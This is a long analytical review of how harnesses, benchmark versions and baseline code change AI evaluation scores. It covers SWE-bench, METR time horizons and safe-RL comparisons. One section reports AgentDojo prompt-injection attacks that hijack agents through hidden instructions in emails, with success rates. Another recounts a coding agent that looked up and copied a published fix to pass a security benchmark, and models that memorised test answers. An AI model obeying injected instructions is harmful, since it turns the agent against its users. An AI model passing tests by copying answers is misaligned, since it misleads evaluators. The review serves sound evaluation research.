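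The team introduced the ToxiGen labelling bug during the series of repairs that began with the first failure. The new scoring code searched for the two words it needed among the model's 50 most probable next words, and usually found neither. The team noticed the bug only because someone inspected the raw probabilities for each model and benchmark after the rerun.

This is one team's experience with two models and 200 questions per benchmark. Li and colleagues deliberately listed only failures that readers could not see in the reported numbers, so the list does not show how common such failures are. They also report that none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark earned the status "confirmatory". This result is not evidence about the benchmarks, because two of the six required checks were still only proposals, so no combination could have passed.

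All the published numbers in *SafetyRepro* come from a rerun after a code audit found eight problems. The fix that changed the results most was to stop the program from cutting off prompts.

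## How much of an AI agent's score comes from the code around the model?

An AI agent may act dozens of times before anyone scores the result, and the code around the model, called the harness (or, in many papers, the scaffold), handles every step. Most measurements of the harness's effect on scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and similar requests from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code and succeeds if the project's tests pass. The benchmark measures coding ability, but safety tests of agents depend on the same kind of harness.

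### One task, step by step

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in how a program handles dates. The harness builds a prompt from the bug report, general instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a command, such as a search for the faulty function. The harness extracts the command, runs it, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness stops it. A small change to the harness at any of these stages can change the result.

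The prompt may contain conflicting instructions. AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, asks for an empty answer if the agent cannot find the information. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the harness they used gave a different instruction for this case. Some models then explained why they were not answering, which lowered their accuracy because the explanation counted as an answer. The prompt can also leak answers. The official harness for an airline customer-service benchmark included worked examples taken from the test. The researchers discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs they had to discard.

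An agent can do better with fewer tools. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list a case in which the software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2 and the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent.

Next, the harness has to recognise the model's command. Some harnesses receive commands as structured data from the model's provider, while others extract them from text, as Zhu and colleagues describe. One harness may therefore run a command that another rejects as malformed. The score also depends on whether the model can retry a rejected command. Suppose a task takes 30 commands, the model garbles 1 percent of them, and a garbled command ends the run. Then 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent, of runs would avoid being cut short. With one retry allowed per command, 99.7 percent would. A model that could otherwise solve 60 percent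 of the tasks would score about 44 percent without retries and 60 percent with them.

On a long task, the history can become too long for the model to read at once, so the harness drops or summarises the older parts. If it drops an error message from step 3, the agent may repeat the same failed repair at step 40.

A routine update can also change the stopping rule. UK AISI's *Changelog* for its evaluation framework, Inspect, records a bug fix in October 2026 for certain agents that reach a limit. Reaching the limit now ends only that agent's work, not the whole task, so a second agent can still review the work if the task calls for it.

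### Checking the 48-point gap

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness (the code around the model) often affects the score more than the choice between models of similar ability. In their largest example, one model's score on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard differed by "nearly 48 percentage points" between harnesses. The original numbers are on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a results page from Kapoor and colleagues' project that covers 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. The page compares SWE-Agent, a harness built for editing code, with a generalist harness that uses the same setup on several benchmarks.

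| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist | Cost, SWE-Agent | Cost, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 54% | 6% | $259 | $87 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 50% | 2% | $248 | $32 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | $163 | $58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | $506 | $128 |

The 48-point figure is accurate. It corresponds to 24 of the 50 tasks, far too many to be chance, even though each result in the table comes from a single run. The low-effort o4-mini beats GPT-5 by 8 points (four tasks) in SWE-Agent but trails it by 6 points (three tasks) in the generalist harness. These gaps are small enough that the reversal could be chance.

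Only one of the two harnesses was specialised for the test, so they differed in much more than a few settings. By the page's figures, the agents also cost about three to eight times as much to run in SWE-Agent, but those figures leave out discounts for repeated text and so overstate its cost.

A compatibility problem may explain part of the gap. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini without a setting that many harnesses relied on, and Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several harnesses. They do not report whether this affected the scores above. In what appear to be the generalist harness's results, every Claude model scored at least 24 percent and no other company's model scored above 12. Running o3 cost $586, and it solved no tasks. It solved 46 percent in the other harness, so it probably had trouble with the generalist harness as well as with the bugs. But GPT-4.1, which still had the setting,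 also fell from 44 to 2 percent, so the missing setting cannot be the whole explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also write that these gaps are much larger than the differences between models within either harness. This is true of the three models they name, which differ by 22 points in SWE-Agent and 28 in the generalist harness, but not of the whole leaderboard. Within SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high reasoning effort scored 72 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 24 percent, also a 48-point gap, and DeepSeek R1 scored 6 percent or less.

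### Smaller gaps and a controlled test

The other two figures in the position paper come from Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), which reports that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang and colleagues correctly present these as maximums, not typical differences. They read the percentages as percentage points, which is probably what Epoch AI meant.

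According to Epoch AI, the harness has the biggest influence on scores on this benchmark, but the biggest source of variation in evaluations generally is the company that hosts the model, especially for open-weight models such as Kimi. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others rejected requests because of rate limits. The developer MiniMax reported that its own model's score on another agent benchmark differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to the model. Comparisons of harnesses therefore need to use the same host and connection.

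Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test with three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries or context compression. The improved one added both, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
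|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and designed the harnesses to range from bare to elaborate. Adding a weaker fourth model or using three harnesses of similar quality would have lowered the ratio.

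The test still addresses a common practical problem, since people who consult a leaderboard are often choosing between models with similar scores. It is good evidence that improving the harness can raise a score by more than the gap between such models, but weaker evidence that harnesses change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six involve a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

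These results also come from a benchmark that the best models have since nearly solved. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the top three models in September 2026 scored between 96.2 and 97.0 percent in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness. A better harness could add at most 4 points to those scores, though a faulty one could still lower them by much more.

### What a security benchmark tells the agent

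In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (October 2026), Le, Shi and Xing changed the information available to an agent repairing security bugs while keeping the bugs and the model the same. They collected 112 real bugs from 84 projects, each with a proof of concept, which is an input or short program that triggers the bug. A repair passes the basic test if the proof of concept no longer triggers the bug. It passes a stricter test if it also satisfies the tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the bug.

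In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.0 attempted every bug twice, once with instructions for building and testing the project and once without.

| Language (bugs) | Basic test, without | Basic test, with | Developers' tests, without | Developers' tests, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ (25) | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Go (62) | 72.6% | 69.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Rust (25) | 80.0% | 84.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
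| All (112) | 74.1% | 77.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% |

Le and colleagues had predicted that C and C++ would benefit most, because Go and Rust projects usually share standard build commands while C and C++ projects each have their own. The 20-point gain fits this explanation but amounts to only five bugs. Even if the instructions helped on five bugs and hurt on none, a two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.06. The smaller changes could easily be noise.

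A second experiment, which let the agent read the proof of concept for each bug, had a clearer effect. For the Go bugs, where the proof of concept was a short program, the basic pass rate rose from 69.4 to 95.2 percent, or 16 more bugs. The pass rate on the stricter developers' tests rose by only 6.5 points, so most of the extra repairs blocked the known trigger but failed those tests. For C and C++, the proof of concept was usually an unreadable data file, and access to it made no difference. Two benchmarks can therefore both "provide a proof of concept" and give the agent very different amounts of help.

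In this study, replacing Sonnet 4.0 with the newer Claude Opus 4.7, with the same harness and instructions, raised the basic pass rate over all bugs by 12.5 points, from 77.7 to 90.2 percent, compared with a 3.6-point change from the build instructions.

In several cases, Le and colleagues saw agents search the web for a bug's public report and copy the published fix. In the case they describe in detail, they gave the coding agent Claude Code a bug from a public Go package and left web search on, which is the default. The agent's first four actions after reading the description were web requests, and the fourth retrieved the developers' own fix. It then submitted a similar repair, which passed both tests. This shows that search can let an agent pass by looking up the answer instead of working out the repair, but Le and colleagues do not measure how much it raises the average score. Turning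 off the search tool may not be enough, because an agent that can run commands can also download pages directly or find the fix in the project's version history.

Other faults lowered scores. Claude Code used a second model to check each command for safety, but Le and colleagues' setup could not reach that model. Every command was therefore delayed by about two minutes, which limited an agent to at most 30 commands in an hour-long run. In another case, the agent wrote a good repair and also improved a test file. The scoring program then failed to add the developers' test to the same file and marked the repair as wrong. Such conflicts affected up to about 32 percent of bugs in one full run.

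Le and colleagues also reviewed 13 existing benchmarks and datasets for the same faults. None blocked internet access at the network level, and six kept the full version history, where an agent might find the fix. These counts show how many benchmarks and datasets made leaks possible, not how often agents used them.

### A government fork of AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a safety benchmark from ETH Zurich that tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent. The agent gets an ordinary request, such as summarising an email, but the material it reads contains hidden instructions to do something harmful. An attack succeeds if the agent carries them out.

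The US government's AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), forked this benchmark. The official description of the fork, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), lists four changes:

- It connects AgentDojo to the Inspect framework.
- It fixes bugs in the tasks and removes some low-quality ones.
- It adds attacks that try to steal large amounts of data.
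- It adds an environment with a command line, where an attack can try to run a harmful program.

The original project has since adopted most of the bug fixes and the data-theft tasks, so the two versions have partly converged again.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that stronger attacks and repeated attempts each greatly raised the attack success rate against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the office environment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time and the strongest new attack 81 percent. CAISI and its British counterpart had designed the new attacks for this model and tested them on user tasks they had not used during development. For five selected harmful tasks, giving the attacker 25 tries instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

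CAISI gives no separate score for the bug fixes, so their effect is unknown. Both the old and new attacks presumably ran on the repaired version, in which case the fixes contributed nothing to the 70-point increase. But the difference between 81 percent and an older published score would reflect the changed tasks and harness as well as the new attacks.

UK AISI's *AgentDojo*, which documents a British port that includes the American extensions, lists results for the same named attack and the same versions of two models. These results give some idea of how much those other changes can matter.

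| Result | Original | Port |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o hijacked | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet hijacked | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o completed the user's task despite an attack | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the user's task despite an attack | 77.3% | 71.9% |

GPT-4o appears much harder to hijack in the port. The 16-point drop is too large to be chance, though the small rise for Claude could be. The results do not show what caused the drop, because Inspect runs the agent's loop in the port, the task versions may differ, and the two GPT-4o tests were about a year apart. If a researcher tested a useless defence on GPT-4o in the port and used the original score as the baseline, the defence would seem to prevent a third of successful attacks.

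### Partial benchmarks and changed harnesses

Developers and independent testers sometimes run only part of a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems to evaluate o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solved 70 percent of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8 percent on all 500, if it failed every missing problem, to 71.4 percent, if it solved them all. That range is larger than many differences between competing models' scores. If the missing problems were hard to run but not especially hard to solve, the real effect was probably much smaller.

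Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses a different subset size (484 problems) and notes a significant upgrade to its harness in February 2026. Unless Epoch AI retested older models after the upgrade, their scores could be too low to compare fairly with those of newer models on the same page.

A tester can check a setup by reproducing a known result. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes finding and fixing several problems in Harbor, a public framework for running agents. The center also used Harbor to reproduce OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 scores with OpenAI's own coding harness. This makes a serious fault in that combination unlikely, though one could still occur with a different model or harness.

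### A common harness or the best one?

Researchers disagree about how to compare agents fairly. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, because customising the harness for each model may tune it to the test. To measure the best performance currently available, it instead recommends testing leading products such as Claude Code, which have their own harnesses.

Zhu and colleagues pointed out that testing with a shared harness compares models, while testing with separate harnesses compares complete systems. But a shared harness can still favor one model, as the retry example shows. Suppose model A can solve 60 percent of tasks but garbles 1 percent of its commands, while model B can solve 50 percent and garbles 0.1 percent.

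| Score | No retries | One retry per command |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 44 | 60 |
| Model B | 49 | 50 |

Both comparisons treat the models identically, but they have different winners. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test of web browsing, where Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in the other. Choosing either harness as the standard would favor one company's models. A standard judge can also favor some models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that language-model judges accept failed repairs more often when a more capable agent wrote them.

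It makes sense to let each model use its best harness because customers buy complete systems, but the score then also reflects how much work each developer put into its harness. The comparison should also include cost. In the web-browsing test, two systems differed by two points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

In safety research, the choice of harness depends on the claim being tested. If a developer claims that new training makes a model harder to hijack, testers should run the old and new models in the same harness. If the claim is that a product is safe to use, they should test the product's own harness, including any filters that block attacks. If the claim is that a model cannot do something dangerous, they should use the strongest harness they can build, because a weak one could hide the ability and a determined attacker could use a stronger one.

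Running every model in several harnesses shows whether the models' ranking depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest using at least two models and two harnesses and keeping everything else the same. This design is the most informative for generalising about models, but it multiplies the cost. Kapoor and colleagues already had to rely on single runs for most of their results because testing one model on some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars.

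## When should a benchmark be changed, and how can results stay comparable?

Freezing a benchmark would prevent many of the mismatches described so far, because every score would come from the same tasks, code and scoring rule. It would also preserve the benchmark's faults. Suppose a frozen benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them have broken tests that reject correct answers. System A solves 75 percent of the sound tasks and system B solves 85 percent, so A scores 60 and B scores 68. Both scores are too low, but the order is right. Now suppose A's training data included some of the official solutions, and A can therefore reproduce the arbitrary details that 10 of the broken tests require. A then scores 70 and ranks above B, although B is better at the sound tasks and the two scores are comparable.

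### Faults that expert reviewers missed

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for such faults. Their tool, BenchGuard, is for benchmarks in which an agent writes and runs code. It gives a model the four parts of a task (the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring program and the software environment) and prompts it to look for contradictions between them. Human experts then check the findings.

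ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis tasks, which its creators and nine subject experts reviewed in several rounds. The audit still found 12 defects, and the creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions name one data file and the reference solution reads another. In another task, the agent must list drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the scoring program searches for ordinary drug names such as Foscarnet. An agent can pass only by ignoring the instructions. At most 12 percent of the tasks contain one of these defects, but other tasks may have defects that the audit missed.

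BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a better test of the tool because experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks separately. They revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of the 50. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and at least one of five models identified 20. The whole audit cost less than $15. (Some of the team work for Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks.)

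The five models also produced 272 findings that did not match an expert revision. Sorting through these took less than an hour and left five distinct problems that looked serious. In one task, for example, the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention, which all five models noticed and the experts missed. At least one of the experts' 17 revisions was unnecessary, because it added a formatting rule to a question whose judge already accepted either format.

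Repairs like these can raise or lower scores. Tu and colleagues report that correcting ScienceAgentBench did both, depending on the model and its settings.

### OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a repaired version of SWE-bench. To make it, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems in 2024, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the repaired version too.

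One reason was a new audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

| Flaw | Problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 26 |
| Other | 7 |

In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name can fail. In another, the tests cover three bugs that the developers had fixed together, but the description covers only one.

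The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the full set of 500, but the true share could be higher because nobody audited the rest. Reviewing a model's failures uncovers tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient are more likely to belong to problems it passes. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which SWE-bench tests accepted incorrect repairs. A patch that corrected only the overly strict tests would therefore raise scores and leave the lenient tests in place.

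The other reason was that models had seen the answers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, its reasoning included a parameter name that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and the release that introduced it.

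Vals AI's best result in September 2026 was 97 percent. If that covers all 500 problems with the original tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Either the flaws are less of an obstacle than the engineers thought, or the model had information that the descriptions leave out.

OpenAI recommended switching to a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because correcting the tests would not have removed the solutions that models had already memorised. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorised answers on SWE-bench Pro, but calls it "not perfect". BenchGuard could be an inexpensive way to check a benchmark like this, but Tu and colleagues have not yet tested it on benchmarks that involve repairing bugs in whole projects.

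These cases suggest that a benchmark is worth repairing when a fault changes which answers pass. Cosmetic faults can wait for the next planned release, because each new version reduces the number of earlier results that researchers can compare directly. If models have memorised the answers, the benchmark needs new problems.

### Linking an old version to a new one

Zhu and colleagues recommend "bridge evaluations". The maintainers give the changed benchmark a new version number and run several existing systems, the anchors, on both versions, using the same tasks where possible. They then publish how each anchor's score and rank changed.

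Here is an invented example with four anchors and two possible outcomes of a patch.

| Anchor | Old version | New version, first outcome | New version, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 46 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 72 |
| D | 70 | 76 | 70 |

In both outcomes, the average score rises by 6 points. In the first, every system gains exactly that much. A new system that scores 74 on the new version would probably have scored about 68 on the old one, slightly below D's 70. The patch is harmless as long as nobody compares the 74 with D's old score.

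In the second outcome, the patch repaired an answer parser that had missed the format A and C use. A and C each gain 12 points, B and D gain nothing, and C overtakes D. A new system that scores 74 might have scored 62 on the old version if it uses that format, or 74 if it does not, so subtracting the average shift of 6 would be wrong either way. The second patch may well be the more valuable one, because the old ranking was wrong, but old and new scores cannot be combined after it.

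Zhu and colleagues suggest presenting two versions as a linked series only if the shifts are roughly uniform and the ranking is stable, and otherwise treating them as separate tests. They have not tried this rule on a real benchmark and give no threshold for "roughly uniform". The anchors also need to resemble the systems that people will later compare. If all four anchors had used the same answer format as B and D, the second patch would have appeared to change nothing.

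When a patch affects only the scoring, the maintainers can rescore stored outputs from the anchors. This takes very little compute and removes the chance variation between runs.

### How METR changed its tasks

The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite because recent models could already do most of it. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Many of the removed or updated tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes. METR also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect.

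METR estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the others were no longer available, and some very old ones would have needed a substantially different harness. METR listed both the old and new estimates, in minutes, for these seven models.

| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
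| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Both versions rank the models in the same order, but older models' horizons got shorter and recent models' got longer, which makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which raises the growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The two estimates use slightly different sets of models. By Zhu and colleagues' rule, these versions would not form a linked series. Claims about the speed of progress do not carry over from one version to the other, though a claim that GPT-5 outperforms o3 does.

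METR notes that most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals. This is weak reassurance, because those intervals account for the variation expected from a completely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

METR also published a trend from 2019 onwards that combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. Its doubling time is about 196 days, the same as before. But the estimated horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell sharply, and the estimates for the three older models might also have changed if METR had been able to retest them. The two long-term trends therefore agree partly because they share those three estimates.

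The most useful part of METR's exercise was separating the effect of the harness from the effect of the tasks. For o3, METR measured the horizon with all four combinations of harness and task set.

| o3's time horizon, in minutes | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

Changing the harness cut the horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and added 3 minutes on the new ones. Changing the tasks added 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect. Averaging over the two orders, as in the invented braking example, attributes +31.5 minutes to the tasks and −6.5 to the harness, for a total increase of 25 minutes. Each horizon estimate has a wide confidence interval (49 to 171 minutes for the first), so the exact split is very uncertain, but the results support METR's conclusion that the tasks mattered more than the harness. The harness still had some effect,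 since o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks.

Correcting the statistics can also change some models' results more than others. METR (2026) later found a mistake in its regularisation, a term that restrains the curve it fits to each model's successes and failures. Fixing it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less. The January figures above predate this correction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels the two suites separately, dates the correction and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January suite. Readers can therefore tell which version a number comes from if whoever quotes it includes the label and the date.

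Two versions of a benchmark are not equivalent just because both are measured in minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In that 2-to-30-minute range, a small change in a model's success rate may also change its horizon substantially, which could help explain the large drops for the two GPT-4 versions.

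Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. This applies to METR's next update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, such as designing an AI evaluation for METR's researchers to score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks scored by human judgement need an even more careful link to the old series, because they also change the measurement protocol.

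### Three remedies that have exposed weak baselines

Versioning a benchmark does not fix a comparison in which the older method's code or settings are poor. Researchers have used three remedies, and each has changed the result of a comparison or exposed a fault behind one.

Differential testing against the original code is the most direct check. Hundal and colleagues applied it to complete training runs of PPO, but it takes much less computation on small parts of a program. Suppose two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian receive the same episodes, with an average cost of 45, a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01. Both should raise the penalty weight λ by 0.2. If one of them divides the cost by the 1,000 steps in an episode but not the limit, it will lower λ by about 0.25, or leave it at zero if it is already there. A researcher can find this mistake in seconds with such a test, whereas in a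 finished training run it would look like an unsafe baseline. A similar test would have exposed the DeepSpeed bug, because a batch should produce the same gradient whether the program processes it whole or in four parts.

This method works only if the original code still runs. Random numbers also complicate it, because two correct programs may draw them in different orders. Finding a difference does not show which program is right or how much the difference matters. Hundal and colleagues could not explain most of the discrepancies they found.

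If the original code no longer runs, researchers can train the baseline in a second framework and compare the final scores, as Limozin and colleagues did for supervised fine-tuning. This requires another full set of training runs, and it can miss bugs that both frameworks share. For example, OpenRLHF and early versions of verl both had the averaging bug, so their scores could have matched and still been wrong. Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference in scores they will accept.

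The third remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget and report it. This remedy has the best evidence, since equal tuning shrank or removed claimed gains in studies of language models, optimisers and preference training. It also takes much more computing. Comparing five methods on eight tasks with five seeds takes 200 runs. Trying 20 settings per method and task, with only one run per setting, adds 800 more, which makes the total five times as large.

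An equal number of tries can still be unfair if the search range suits only one method. Suppose a group tries twenty learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01 for each method, but the baseline works best at 0.0001. None of the twenty will be a good setting for the baseline. A paper should report the search range and the best value found for each method. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the range was probably too narrow.

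### Remedies with less evidence

Two other common recommendations are to pin software versions and publish every change. Both make a comparison easier to repeat, but none of the studies described here measured how often they prevent a false gain.

Pinning means recording the exact version of every library. A container goes further by packaging the program with its libraries and much of the operating system. Both take little effort at the start of a project, but reconstructing the original setup years later can be very difficult. Pinning would probably have made some of the repairs in the audit by Chu and colleagues unnecessary, but not those to benchmarks that mixed old and new calls to the same library.

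A container also cannot hold constant everything that affects a score. It does not include the graphics processor or the model behind a company's online service, which the company may update or withdraw. It preserves bugs too, so a container with a faulty version of DeepSpeed would reproduce the same weak baseline every time.

Publishing the exact changes usually means releasing a diff, a file that lists every line added to or removed from a named version of the code. Version-control software generates one automatically, so this takes only a few minutes. Readers can then see whether a patch changed a file path, which is probably harmless, or the size of a hazard, which is not. But they can't tell from a diff how much a change affects the score, since a one-line edit can matter more than a thousand-line one. Someone still has to run the old method on both versions, as CRAX's developers did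 for one method on one task. A group that keeps its test questions secret could still publish a description of each change and the anchors' scores.

### One library for every method

Running every method in one library avoids much of this work, but it cannot make every comparison fair. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) shows what kinds of difference can remain. On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it compares a safe RL method called RADPO with five others, using six seeds for each. RADPO predicts how likely the agent is to incur a cost and how soon, and subtracts a penalty from the reward based on that prediction. Its policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one.

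RADPO and four of the five baselines had a cost limit of 25, but the fifth baseline, RESPO, had a limit of zero because its formulation requires one. Simsir and colleagues disclose this and include RESPO as an example of a method with strict safety requirements. The limits can't easily be matched, because RADPO's rule for adjusting its penalty divides by the limit and so cannot run with a limit of zero without changes. If RESPO earns less reward than RADPO, part of the difference may come from RESPO's stricter limit.

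The paper also includes a version of RADPO that only maximises reward. This is a well-matched baseline for the safety mechanism because both versions use a diffusion policy. Adding the mechanism substantially reduced violations while keeping returns competitive, particularly on the navigation tasks. Standard methods such as SAC-Lag differ from RADPO in both the type of policy and the way they handle costs, so a lead over them shows that the complete method did better, but not which part was responsible.

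A shared library also makes errors less frequent but more widespread. If ten groups each write their own baseline, with a 10 percent chance of a serious bug in each, one of the ten papers will be wrong on average, and readers may notice because its results disagree with the other nine. If all ten groups instead use one carefully tested library with a 2 percent chance of a serious bug, the expected number of wrong papers falls from 1 to 0.2. But any such bug affects all ten papers, so comparing them won't expose it. The DeepSpeed bug remained in widely used software for about a year and a half. Fixing a library corrects future runs for everybody at once, but it does not correct the papers already published.

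The library's versions of older methods are also new implementations and may behave differently from the originals, as the different results for CPO in OpenAI's 2019 code and OmniSafe suggest. One sensible compromise is to run all methods in the library and at least one important baseline in its original code too, which takes much less work than running every method in both. If the two versions of that baseline differ by 5 points, readers know to be careful with a 3-point gain.

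### Do reviews and checklists change practice?

Expert review removes many faults, but the benchmarks above show that it also misses some. Three engineers had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and a later audit still found at least 82 flawed ones. Later checks also found faults in ScienceAgentBench, which had gone through several rounds of review, and in BIXBench, which had gone through an independent review. These checks tested for different things than the earlier reviews. For instance, BenchGuard compares the parts of a task with each other, while a human reviewer who knows what the task is supposed to mean may overlook a missing instruction.

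Requiring somebody outside the team to install and run a benchmark's code would be more useful than only requiring the team to publish it. A checklist that asks whether the code is public would have approved most of the safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues audited, although fewer than half ran unmodified. The manual work in that audit took about seven hours per benchmark for two testers combined, which is a lot for an unpaid reviewer but little compared with the time that later users may spend making repairs without sharing them.

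Published warnings seem to have had limited effect. Henderson and colleagues showed in 2017 that two implementations of one algorithm could score very differently, yet Hundal and colleagues found papers as late as 2024 that treated implementations as interchangeable. Reports of repeated training runs were still rare in Türkoğlu's 2026 sample. These studies cover different fields and did not follow the same groups over time, so they cannot show whether practice would have been worse without the warnings. The problems are still common enough, however, to justify readers checking each paper themselves.

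### A checklist for a claimed safety gain

1. Did the researchers rerun the older method or copy its score? A copied score is useful only if it comes from the same version of the benchmark.
2. Does "safe" mean the same thing for both methods? In safe RL, compare the cost limit and the episode length. For language models, compare the judge, the requests and the number of attempts.
3. Does the rerun baseline come close to its published score on the original version? If it is much lower, suspect the code or the settings.
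4. How many settings did the researchers try for each method, and did they run the chosen ones again with new seeds?
5. If they changed the benchmark, did they publish the changes and test several older systems on both versions?
6. If all the methods share one library, has anyone compared its baselines with the original code?
7. Is the gain larger than both the variation between runs and the likely effect of any mismatch that remains?
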